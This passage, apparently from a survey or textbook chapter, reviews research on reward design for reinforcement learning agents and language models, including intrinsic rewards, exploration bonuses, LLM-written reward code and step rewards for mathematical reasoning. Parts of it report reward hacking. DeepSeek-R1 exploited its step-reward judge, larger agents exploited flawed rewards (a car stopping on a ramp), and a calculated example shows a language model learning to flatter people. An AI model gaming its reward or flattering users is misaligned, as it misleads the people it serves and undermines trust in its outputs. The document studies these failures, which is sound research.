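When a critic of the second kind switches to a new reward, the inner agent may still be far from food because of the old one, so the first few steps reveal little about the new reward. An algorithm called AtEase therefore keeps each reward for a while before judging it, and finds by trial how long is enough. Bratman and colleagues show that AtEase eventually does nearly as well as an agent that had the best reward on the list from the start. The time this takes grows polynomially with the time a reward needs to show its average effect.

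The first experiment used a foraging world of 5 × 3 squares, with a poor but endless food supply in each corridor and one much better food item that moved when eaten. AtEase chose among 125 rewards, which combined three features with five possible weights each. Scores covered all 20,000 steps, so any food an agent missed while its critic tried a bad reward counted against it. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, learning a reward worked better than using the time to plan more deeply with the task reward. With more time, the planner with the task reward did better, and at depth 11 it was optimal.

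This settles the question of computing time for that experiment but not the question of information, because one of the three features was the distance to the better food, which the planner with the task reward had no access to. A designer could have supplied this distance as a leaf value with almost no extra computation. By the proof for exact planners, no reward could have done better here than the best leaf value once the model was correct.

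The later foraging experiments used UCT in a larger world with pits. They replaced the distance with a measure of model error, which does not require knowing where the food is.

| Task and model | Where learning a reward did better |
|---|---|
| Foraging, correct model | below about 8 ms per decision |
| Foraging, learned model | at every setting tested |
| Dark rooms, incorrect given model | below about 2 ms |
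| Dark rooms, incorrect learned model | at every setting tested |

The planners with learned models gained the most, partly because their internal rewards made them explore, which improved their models sooner. The planners with the task reward explored by taking a random action 10% of the time. A planner that added a standard fading exploration bonus to the task reward would have been a stronger baseline, but Bratman and colleagues didn't test one.

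In a task where a taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger, no single reward on the list helped much. A critic that used Q-learning to choose a new reward in each state did much better. It could reward the taxi first for reaching the passenger and later for reaching the destination, so the inner agent needed to plan only as far as the next subgoal. When the agent had a correct model and less than about 4 milliseconds per decision, this method beat planning with the task reward. With a learned model it did badly, possibly because the inner agent kept changing while the critic was learning about it.

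Bratman and colleagues also ran the comparison in Othello, on 6 × 6 and 8 × 8 boards. PGRD learned a weight for each square over 30,000 games against a fixed UCT opponent. At the largest setting, learning the weights nearly doubled the time per move. Even so, the agent that learned its reward won more often than a planner that used the task reward and took the same time per move.

In all these tests, the planners with the task reward used the best depth and number of paths that fitted the time limit, so their settings were fair. In Othello, however, they learned nothing from the 30,000 games, while the planners with a learned reward learned from every result. A planner could have kept the task reward and used those games to learn leaf values. Sorg's own Othello experiments included such planners, and at some depths they did as well as the planner with the learned reward.

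### Rewards for agents that learn

PGRD adjusts the reward of an agent whose planning method is fixed. Learning a reward is harder when the agent's policy is also changing, because the reward affects behaviour only by changing what the agent learns. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) proposes an algorithm for this case that uses one neural network for the policy and another to compute an internal reward for each action.

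The algorithm alternates between two updates. It first adjusts the policy to earn more of the task reward plus the internal reward. Then it adjusts the internal reward so that this policy update would have led to more task reward. By the chain rule, the second adjustment is a product of two effects:

(effect of the new policy on task reward) × (effect of the internal reward on the new policy)

Suppose that jumping more often at a certain point in a game would raise the score. A higher internal reward for jumping there would make the agent jump more often, so the algorithm raises that reward. This is called a meta-gradient because the algorithm takes a gradient of a learning step. To reduce the experience needed, the algorithm uses the same episode to estimate how the reward affects the policy and how the policy affects the score. It then corrects the second estimate because the old policy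 produced that episode.

The algorithm evaluates an internal reward by its effect on a single policy update, so it would assign no value to a reward that helps only after thousands of updates, such as the one that made simulated animals practise on empty boxes before the food arrived.

Zheng and colleagues tested the algorithm on 15 Atari games with A2C, a policy gradient method that was standard at the time. Each agent played for 50 million steps, with five runs per game. The agents with learned internal rewards scored higher than those with the task reward alone in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine of them. In 13 of the games, they also beat agents that received a constant bonus for each step survived.

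The internal-reward agent and the baseline had equal data in each run, but not equal tuning. For the internal reward, Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of six weights and four values of another setting in each game, and reported the best result. The baseline kept its default settings. If the internal reward had no effect and the 24 combinations differed only by luck, the best of them would still beat the baseline with a probability of 24/25 in each game, and about 54% in all 15 games. The internal reward's wins in all 15 games are therefore weak evidence that it helps. The larger gains are harder to explain by luck, but a search over the baseline's settings might have reduced them.

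Their second set of experiments is fairer. They trained five simulated robots with PPO for a million steps, with ten runs each, and used the same internal-reward settings for every robot. To make learning harder, they accumulated the task reward and delivered it only every 20 steps. The learned internal reward significantly improved performance on four robots and worsened it on the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. It also beat the constant survival bonus on four robots and matched it on the other, even though they chose the bonus's size separately for each robot.

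Zheng and colleagues then trained the policy on the learned reward alone. Three of the robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. The learned reward had evidently captured what the task required. It could be given at every step, so it may have helped mainly by making up for the 20-step delay in the task reward. In that case, it would have been better guidance towards the same goal. The experiments can't show that the robots needed a different goal, because they include no potential-based reward for comparison.

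### Learning how far to trust a hint

A designer may also have a hint of uncertain quality and want the agent to learn whether to follow it. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023; a different team from that of *Unpacking Reward Shaping*) treats this as two nested problems. In the inner problem, an agent trains on a mixture of the task reward, the hint and a learned term until its policy settles. In the outer problem, the paper's method, BARFI, adjusts the mixture so that the settled policy earns more task reward.

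Repeating the whole training for each small change to the mixture would take too much computation. BARFI avoids this by using the fact that the training update is zero once a policy has settled. Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and, with a weight w on the hint, training settles where w − 2θ = 0. Then θ = w/2, so we can calculate without retraining that raising w by 0.1 raises the settled θ by 0.05. For a neural network, the same calculation requires inverting a very large matrix. BARFI approximates the inverse so that time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

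Unlike the single-update method, this takes account of where training ends up. However, it assumes that the inner training really has settled.

BARFI also learns the inner agent's discount factor and penalises high discount factors. This favours rewards that lead even a short-sighted agent to a good policy, much as optimal leaf values let a one-step planner act optimally.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change the average update of a policy gradient method that uses the full return of each episode, because the shaping rewards from any state onwards add up to the same total whatever the agent does. They show that shaping can, however, make the updates noisier. Shaping can still affect methods that rely on value estimates partway through an episode.

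In their main test, they gave agents good and bad hints on cart-pole, where the maximum score is 500, and on Mountain Car, where it is about 1. The hints in the last column rewarded high speed, and the others rewarded particular actions.

| How the agent used the hint | Cart-pole, good hint | Cart-pole, bad hint | Mountain Car, good hint | Mountain Car, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
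| Added to the task reward | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| As a potential | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in every column. Adding the hint directly worked just as well when the hint was good, but did very badly on cart-pole with a bad hint.

In the cart-pole results for the potential, the agent failed with good advice and got a perfect score with bad advice. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the hint's dependence on actions and to discounting, which leaves a small penalty when the agent keeps following the hint. A simpler explanation is that an agent will avoid the actions the hint recommends if it doesn't add an action-dependent potential back before choosing, so bad advice steers it away from bad actions. The cart-pole scores in the bottom row therefore don't count against potential-based shaping with the usual correction.

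The table shows that BARFI can ignore a bad hint, but not that it does better than an agent that never received one, because no agent in this comparison trained on the task reward alone. The same gap affects the test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where the task reward was forward movement and the hint was a penalty for effort. With the penalty four times as large, only the agents with BARFI learned to run, but a designer who cares only about forward movement could have left the penalty out.

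The clearest example of what BARFI learned comes from a small grid world, where reaching the goal was worth 100 and the hint gave 50 for each visit to the central square. An agent that added the two rewards together therefore kept circling the centre, like the bicycle that rode in loops. BARFI learned to penalise the central square, and its agent went to the goal.

### Rewards that follow the learner's progress

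The internal reward that works best for an agent early in learning may be useless to it later. Devidze's doctoral thesis at Saarland University, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), proposes redesigning the reward as the agent improves. In one method, a teacher observes the agent's current policy and picks the rewards that will be most informative at that stage. Agents that start with different policies therefore receive different rewards for the same task.

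The teacher in this method already knows the optimal policy and its values. Learning curves that count only the learner's episodes omit the work of solving the task beforehand, so they do not fairly compare this learner with one that has only the task reward. The teacher is useful when an expert exists and the learner cannot copy the expert's policy.

Devidze also describes a method without a teacher, in which the agent learns a reward from its own experience and combines it with an exploration bonus. The bonus gives the agent a reason to explore before it has received any task reward, which it lacks under PGRD. Separating the effects of the learned reward and the bonus would require comparing this agent with one that adds the same bonus to the task reward but learns no other reward.

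## Results from deep reinforcement learning and language models

Nobody can compute the optimal policy of an Atari game, and testing each candidate reward at this scale takes a full training run. Researchers can therefore only compare one trained agent with another. If the agent with the altered reward scores higher, the altered reward helped that learner within that training budget, but the result doesn't show how close either agent came to the best possible score.

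### A novelty bonus for screens that rarely repeat

The exploration bonuses in the proofs about limited experience depend on n, the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. In a video game the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice, so n stays near zero and the bonus never fades. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, compare several bonuses that get around this. One kind uses pseudo-counts, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016. A model estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens it has trained on. Let ρ be a screen's probability now and ρ′ its probability after the model trains on that screen once more. The pseudo-count is

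N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For a state the agent has visited in 10 of 1,000 steps, ρ is 10/1,000 and ρ′ is 11/1,001, and the formula gives a count, N, of 10. A model that generalises also assigns some probability to new screens that resemble earlier ones, so a new screen in a familiar room gets only a small bonus. The bonus is a weight times 1/√N, the same form as in MBIE-EB.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the probability model with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the second is trained on the screens the agent visits to predict the first one's output. The second network's error is the bonus, which is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent sees more like them. Forbes and colleagues later tried to make this RND bonus safe.

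Burda and colleagues added RND to PPO in six Atari games with rare rewards. Most of their runs lasted 1.97 billion frames. They compared this combination with PPO trained on the task reward alone and with PPO trained with a different bonus, which rewards the agent for failing to predict the result of its action.

| Final average score | Task reward alone | With RND | With prediction-error bonus |
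|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 |

RND made a large difference in three games and little or none in the other three. All the agents discounted the task reward by 0.999, so the gain doesn't come from a longer horizon. The RND agent also differed from plain PPO in that its bonus kept accumulating after a "game over", which required a separate value estimate. In a test on Montezuma's Revenge, letting the bonus continue this way helped the agent find more rooms but hardly changed its average score.

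The bonus didn't make up for the agent's short planning horizon. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the last room is behind two of the doors. To reach it, an agent has to leave two easy doors shut, although opening them would earn points at once. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, and the agent rarely finished the level.

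*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) has an even starker case of a task reward that gives no guidance. Its maze has nine rooms, with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. PPO with only the task reward did not find the goal in any trial. With an added bonus for prediction errors, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. In a preliminary test on five Atari games with rare rewards, adding the bonus without tuning it raised scores in four.

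The same study includes agents that received only the bonus, not the game score. In 75% of 48 Atari games, the better version of this agent scored more than random play. This result reflects the design of the games as much as the bonus, because designers tend to put points where the player meets something new, and a player who dies goes back to a start screen that is no longer novel. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where novelty and points are less closely related, the agent did worse than random play.

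### Sixty games with a stronger learner

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether the gains carry over to Atari games in general. They used Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network that replays the most informative parts of its past experience more often. The baseline was Rainbow with the task reward and ε-greedy exploration. Every agent trained for 200 million frames, with five runs per game. To add randomness, the emulator repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

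Seven of the 60 games have a reputation for rare rewards and difficult exploration. The scores for five of them were:

| Score after 200 million frames | Task reward alone | RND | Pseudo-counts | Prediction-error bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,470 |
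| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 |

In the other two games, Freeway and Pitfall!, a bonus gave no agent a meaningful gain. The benefit is therefore almost entirely limited to Montezuma's Revenge, the game on which Ali Taïga and colleagues had tuned the bonuses and most earlier researchers had tested theirs.

Across all 60 games, the raw score was higher with RND than with the task reward alone in 25, lower in 34, and equal in one. Many of these differences are small enough to be luck, but some are not. With RND, the score fell from 12,578 to 2,675 in Chopper Command and rose from 44,143 to 56,794 in Yars' Revenge.

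Tuning on a single game could have made the bonuses too strong for other games, so Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and pseudo-counts on five games where exploration is mostly easier. The RND weight stayed the same and the pseudo-count weight fell to a fifth of its earlier value, but neither bonus did better in the easier games outside the tuning set. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

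The two studies seem to disagree about Venture and Private Eye. With the task reward alone, PPO scored 0 and 105 in these games after up to two billion frames, while Rainbow scored 1,592 and 26,039 after a tenth as many. The setups differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but the gaps are large. The bonus made up for a weakness of PPO that Rainbow didn't have. Ali Taïga and colleagues similarly suggest that a bonus helps a learner that will see a rare success only once, because it leads the agent back to that success. Rainbow can replay the success from memory many times, so it needs the bonus less.

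In Private Eye, Rainbow with the task reward scored three times as much as PPO with RND, so a designer would have gained more there by improving the learner than by changing PPO's reward. NoisyNets also keeps the task reward and makes the agent explore by adding learned noise to the network's weights. It was the only method in the study that improved on ε-greedy exploration across the whole suite, although it scored only 2,435 in Montezuma's Revenge.

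### Rewarding the unpredictable

In the PPO experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 400 points with the prediction-error bonus and 2,497 with no bonus. Burda and colleagues found the agent trained with the bonus moving back and forth between two rooms. Because the emulator sometimes repeats an action at random, an agent at the edge of a room can't predict whether its next step will take it into the other room. Its predictions there keep failing however long it trains, so it keeps receiving the bonus.

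Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing random static and never stops watching. Prediction error comes from both the agent's ignorance and chance, and experience reduces only the ignorance. Sorg's variance bonus avoids the problem by measuring only ignorance, but it needs a probability for every environment the agent might be in. RND avoids it with less computation. The fixed network's output depends only on the current screen, so each screen has one correct prediction for the agent to learn.

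Another remedy is to predict only the features of the screen that the agent's actions can affect, which filters out static the agent can't influence. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points to an experiment in which the agent had a remote control, and each press brought up an unpredictable picture. The agent's own action caused the picture, so the method didn't filter it out. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) proposes an extra component for the prediction loss that is meant to handle this kind of noise as well.

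A bonus based on prediction error can mislead an agent even without randomness. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), an early test of such a bonus on 14 Atari games, reports a lower score in Q*bert. When the game's appearance changed abruptly, the prediction model couldn't adapt quickly enough, so nearly every state earned the same bonus.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) suggests turning the prediction error into a potential that depends on the agent's whole history. Suppose the error is 5 in front of the television and 1 elsewhere, with a discount of 0.99. If the error is used directly as a bonus, watching forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. If it is used as a potential, the agent receives 0.99 × 5 − 1 = 3.95 for turning to the television, −0.05 for each further step of watching, and −4.01 for looking away, so it gains nothing by staying. The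 change may also reduce exploration, as with the conversions that Forbes and colleagues tested.

### Turning the bonus down when it hurts

All the Atari bonuses so far had one fixed weight for every game and every stage of training. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, let the agent adjust the weight. Their method, EIPO, trains two policies on shared experience. One pursues the task reward alone. The other pursues

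(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

where α starts at 0.5 and cannot fall below zero. After each stage, the method estimates how much task reward each policy earns. If the policy with the bonus earns less, α rises and the bonus loses influence. If it earns more, α falls. The bonus is thus on probation, and the task reward decides how long it stays.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with PPO and RND on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game and about 49 million frames in most of them. For each method, they estimated the probability that a run beats a run with the task reward alone, averaged over the games. For plain RND, which adds a bonus with a fixed weight, the probability was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). The fixed-weight bonus was therefore no better than the task reward alone on this measure, which agrees with the results for Rainbow. For EIPO, the probability was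 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67).

Fading the bonus out on a fixed schedule worked better than keeping it constant, but EIPO beat the fading version with a probability of 0.59. In most games α rose during training, as one would expect if the agent needs the bonus mainly at the start. In some games it fell, and in Carnival the score jumped late in training just as the bonus gained influence. On a smaller set of games, EIPO also beat the best fixed weight that Chen and colleagues found for each game. This supports the view that the best internal reward for a learner changes as it learns.

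The probability of 0.65 doesn't measure how much task reward EIPO adds, because a narrow win counts the same as a huge one. On the games where RND helps most, the average scores of EIPO and RND are too uncertain to tell which is higher, with intervals of 109 to 875 times PPO's normalised score for EIPO and 86 to 757 times for RND. EIPO also trains two policies, which takes more computation per frame. Its advantage was less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with a prediction-error bonus without changing the other settings. The experiment shows that a temporary change of goal can beat the task reward, but not that it beats the best shaping, because it didn't include a potential-based reward.

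### Reward code written by language models

A language model is trained on text about how people walk, open doors and catch balls, and it can write this knowledge into a reward, whereas a novelty bonus contains no knowledge of the task. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot environment and a description of the task, and asked for a reward program. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates. The researchers trained an agent with each one, gave GPT-4 a summary of the results, and had it write 16 more, for five rounds in all. Across 29 robot tasks, the best program led to a higher task score than the reward written by human experts on 83% of them, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

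Ma and colleagues ran the search from the optimal reward problem, using a language model to suggest candidate rewards. The search takes only 80 training runs, though each takes far more computation than a run in the small worlds. The human-written rewards came with the benchmarks and didn't get a matching search of 80 revisions, so the 83% reflects the combined effect of the language model and the search. The comparison also didn't include a shaping reward built from a good potential, so we don't know from this result whether the robots needed a different goal.

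Xie, Zhao and colleagues similarly found in *Text2Reward* (2023) that generated rewards did as well as or better than expert-written ones on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, object that nothing stops the language model from writing such a program with a reward whose optimal policy fails the task. They say this happens in practice, citing Booth and colleagues, who studied rewards that people had designed by trial and error. That work gives reason for suspicion but is not evidence about Eureka. A search that scores every candidate by the task reward will also discard many of the bad ones.

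### A language model's opinion as a potential

Hounwanou and colleagues want to use the language model's advice without having to trust it. The model first splits the task into subgoals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. It then scores each state s between 0 and 1 for progress towards the current subgoal g. A multiple of this score is the potential, and the agent receives

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

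on top of the task reward. They argue that, by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, even absurd scores leave the optimal policies unchanged.

This holds only while the subgoal stays the same. Suppose the goal is one step away and worth 1, the discount is 0.9, and the language model wrongly outputs "fetch the key" as the first subgoal, which makes the route two steps long. Going straight to the goal is worth 1, and the detour is worth 0.9. When the agent picks up the key, its score for "fetch the key" rises from 0 to 1 and it receives an extra reward of 0.9. The subgoal then changes to "go to the goal", for which the score starts at 0, so the 0.9 is never subtracted. The detour is now worth 1.8, and the agent learns to fetch a key it doesn't need.

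Scoring the new state by the new subgoal, as in γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the guarantee.

Useless subgoals are common enough for this to matter. Hounwanou and colleagues had Qwen-2.5 14B, a small open model, plan 20 tasks in a grid world. On average, its plans had eight subgoals, 5.3 of which matched nothing in a handwritten plan. Its plans covered 55% of the subgoals in the handwritten ones. The matching rule compares words, so some of the unmatched subgoals may be harmless rephrasings.

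Their numerical check of the theorem uses an environment with three states and never changes the subgoal, so it couldn't reveal the problem. It also lets the final state have a nonzero potential. The four potentials they tried didn't change the best policy, but a potential of −20 on the final state only, which their proposition permits, would make finishing worth −15.3. An agent would then do better to move between the other two states forever.

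Hounwanou and colleagues don't claim that their method, which has a guarantee, learns faster than a learner without advice, and they leave the larger experiments for later. So far, the only evidence of better performance comes from rewards without a guarantee.

### Rewards for the steps of a solution

A language model can also be the agent. When it solves a mathematics problem, the state is the problem and everything the model has written so far, and an action adds the next step. The usual task reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A 20-step solution therefore receives a single number, which doesn't show which step went wrong.

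*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards only for correct final answers and for keeping to a format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also tried rewarding intermediate steps but gave this up because steps were hard to define and check, and the model learned to exploit the network that judged them. DeepSeek published no matched comparison, so the result shows that training can work without step rewards, but not that step rewards would have made it worse.

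The model's starting accuracy helps to explain why rewarding only the final answer was enough. If a trainer samples 16 solutions to a problem that the model solves 15% of the time, there is only about a 7% chance that all of them fail, so the model nearly always has a success to learn from. If the model solves the problem one time in a thousand, all 16 fail 98% of the time. A model trained on most of the internet is like Rainbow in Venture, where the task reward was rare but reachable, while problems that the model almost never solves are closer to the nine-room maze.

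Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose a step reward for such cases. They choose a second model, the prover, and let V(s) be the probability that the prover reaches the correct answer if it continues from s. The reward for a step is the change in this probability:

progress = V(s′) − V(s)

After the last step, V is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each step earns the change in V, so if V goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.4, and ends at 1, the steps earn 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. A good step earns credit and a mistake loses it, regardless of what happens later in the solution.

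Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models on mathematics problems and compared a reward that included progress scores with one for the final outcome alone. They report that models trained with the progress scores reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the samples, and that their final accuracy was more than 6% higher. When the researchers instead used the scores to guide a search over solutions, accuracy was more than 8% higher than with outcome scores.

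Obtaining the prover's probabilities also takes computation. Estimating them directly for one ten-step solution, with eight continuations per step, requires the prover to write 80 continuations. Setlur and colleagues train a network to predict the probabilities, which spreads this computation over many solutions but adds prediction errors. Whether progress rewards are worth the extra computation therefore depends on how many solutions the network scores.

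### When progress is a potential

The progress reward looks like potential-based shaping with V as the potential and no discounting. The difference is at the end. Shaping requires a potential of zero in every final state, whereas V is 1 after a correct answer. The progress rewards in the example add up to 0.8, which is the outcome minus the starting probability of 0.2. For any solution, with weight w on the progress reward,

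task reward + w × total progress = (1 + w) × outcome − w × V(start)

All solutions to a problem have the same starting point, so the total reward ranks them in the same order as the task reward. The progress reward is a proper shaping reward plus a second copy of the task reward. The ranking stays the same even if a network's estimate of V is badly wrong halfway through a solution, as long as the final value is the true outcome.

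But Setlur and colleagues' update doesn't use this total. It credits each step with the outcome that follows and the step's own progress, but not with the progress of later steps. A step that raises V from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore keeps its credit of 0.3 even if the model always fails from there. Ordinary policy gradient methods credit a step with all the rewards that follow it, so with potential-based shaping, the rewards for later steps would cancel that credit. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues proved that shaping has no effect on the average update in these methods.

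Rewarding the prover's progress can change what the model learns, for better or worse. On a problem the model almost never solves, the outcome reward is almost always zero, so only the prover's progress distinguishes one step from another. But the same credit can also draw the model towards steps from which the prover could finish the solution and the model can't, so the choice of prover matters. If the prover is the model itself, V(s) is the same for every step the model might take from s, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. The remaining term gives the outcome more weight, which amounts to a higher learning rate.

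Other small changes break the link to a potential. If a trainer rewards gains in V but doesn't penalise losses, the model can earn 0.1 each time it makes an error that lowers V from 0.5 to 0.4 and then corrects it. If each step earns V itself rather than the change in V, 20 steps at 0.5 earn 10, ten times the reward for a correct answer. In both cases, the model can earn more by prolonging a solution than by finishing it.

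## Studies of altered rewards that fail

A flaw in an internal reward does no harm until the agent can exploit it. The bicycle bonus guided short-sighted agents to the goal but trapped an agent that looked one step further ahead. An altered reward can also fail when the designer changes the learning algorithm, moves the agent to a new environment or misjudges how the agent will respond.

### When the agent gets stronger

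Let J(π) be the expected task return of a policy π. Let π₀ be an optimal policy for the task reward and π_R an optimal policy for the internal reward R. An agent that fully optimises whatever reward it receives earns J(π₀) with the task reward and J(π_R) with R. No policy earns more than J(π₀), so the altered reward costs this agent

J(π₀) − J(π_R) ≥ 0

A perfect agent given R loses task score unless π_R, the optimal policy for R, is also optimal for the task. The size of this loss doesn't depend on how much R helped the agent when it was weaker. Suppose a weak agent scores 0.2 on the task with the task reward and 0.6 with R, while a perfect agent scores 1 with the task reward and 0.7 with R. If a designer keeps R as the agent improves from weak to perfect, it starts 0.4 above what the task reward would give and ends 0.3 below. She may not notice the loss, because the score with R still rises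 from 0.6 to 0.7.

If the weak agent already earns more than J(π_R), its score must fall at some point as it improves. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for such falls in four simulations. They trained agents on nine internal rewards, each similar to the task reward but wrong in some part, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

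| Simulation | Flaw in the internal reward | Did larger networks earn less task reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Road traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Road traffic | Rewards high average speed instead of short journeys | Yes, abruptly |
| Road traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Covid restrictions | Penalises harm to health too little | No |
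| Covid restrictions | Ignores political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalises jerky movement too little | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalises shooting | No |
| Insulin dosing | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

In the traffic simulation with the reward for average speed, the agent controls a car that has to join a motorway. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while those with large networks stopped on the ramp, so the passenger never arrived. Stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and merging slows everyone to 28 metres per second. If the agent's car stays on the ramp instead, the others drive at 30 and the average over all 21 cars is 28.6.

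Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. In the traffic simulation, agents that could control their acceleration more finely earned about the same internal reward but less task reward. In Riverraid, larger networks had not lowered the task reward, but longer training eventually did when the internal reward penalised jerky movement too little.

Pan and colleagues scored 30 attempts by each policy with both rewards, and the two scores were positively correlated in every simulation except the one with the merging car. A designer can't rule out this failure by checking that the rewards agree on the behaviour seen so far, because a stronger agent may find behaviour on which they disagree.

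These experiments are limited as evidence about altered rewards. Pan and colleagues chose the reward flaws themselves, and the insulin result depends on judging treatment by its cost. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which many patients would prefer. Pan and colleagues also trained every agent on a flawed reward, so the results don't show whether the small networks did better than they would have with the task reward. The experiments do support the second half of the argument, that greater strength can make a usable reward harmful.

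More recent work analyses the same pattern in language models. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a model that learns from a reward based on people's choices between answers. The reward for an answer is

α × (probability that people accept it) + (1 − α) × (an irrelevant feature that people happened to reward)

Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ), so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Suppose a model gives plain and flattering answers equally often, and people accept 80% of the plain ones and 60% of the flattering ones. Let α be 0.5, and let the irrelevant feature be 1 for flattery and 0 otherwise. The reward is 0.4 for a plain answer and 0.8 for a flattering one. People accept 70% of answers before training, 68% after training with λ = 1, and 60% after training with λ = 0.1, because the model then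 flatters them almost every time. The paper gives another example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. These results are calculated, not measured on trained models.

DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to how designers specify the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Improving the algorithm therefore won't fix the behaviour and may make it worse.

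A designer can avoid the permanent loss by fading the alteration out, so that the agent ends up with the task reward. Timing the fade is difficult because an agent may still need the bonus when it runs out, as happened with PIES in Montezuma's Revenge. Fading also suits only agents that outgrow their limits, unlike the forager without memory.

Restricting the alteration to potential-based shaping guarantees that J(π₀) − J(π_R) is zero. But it also rules out the rewards that can correct a wrong model or errors inside a search tree, where potentials don't help.

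The designer can also keep measuring the task reward as the agent improves. Even if it rises, the agent may still do worse than one trained on the task reward, so she needs to compare the two. Pan and colleagues point out that in applications such as traffic control, the designer may see the task reward rarely or never. They tested whether a program, called a detector, could recognise bad policies by how much their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88% on the Covid policies but only 57% on one set of traffic policies. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one of the five sets of policies.

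### When the learning algorithm changes

An internal reward that suits one learner may be useless to another of similar ability. Booth and colleagues studied how often experts run into this problem. They recruited 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, including 17 doctoral students, from four American research universities. Each had an hour to train an agent in the Hungry-Thirsty world, where episodes lasted 200 steps. The task reward was the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the four numbers of the internal reward, and the designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

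All the available algorithms could learn from the task reward alone, but 97% of the participants altered it. In 53% of cases, the final reward had an optimal policy that did worse on the task in at least one layout of the world. Most participants scored each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the rewards would add up. One gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, as a step towards eating. With that reward, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever.

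Booth and colleagues then checked whether participants had fitted their rewards to a particular learner. They took the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, and retrained agents on every reward each of them had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm. One participant abandoned a reward that led to about 138,000 steps without hunger and submitted one that led to about 1,000.

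The 68% figure may overstate the problem. "Clearly" meant a lead of 20,000 steps out of a million, and each participant had three chances to fail, one for each algorithm. The test also can't distinguish a reward that suited the participant's own settings from one that was a bad choice.

A larger experiment without participants avoids some of these difficulties. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by how much task reward the agents earned with them. They then changed the discount or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. A reward that beat another under the old setting therefore had only about a 52% to 56% chance of beating it under the new one.

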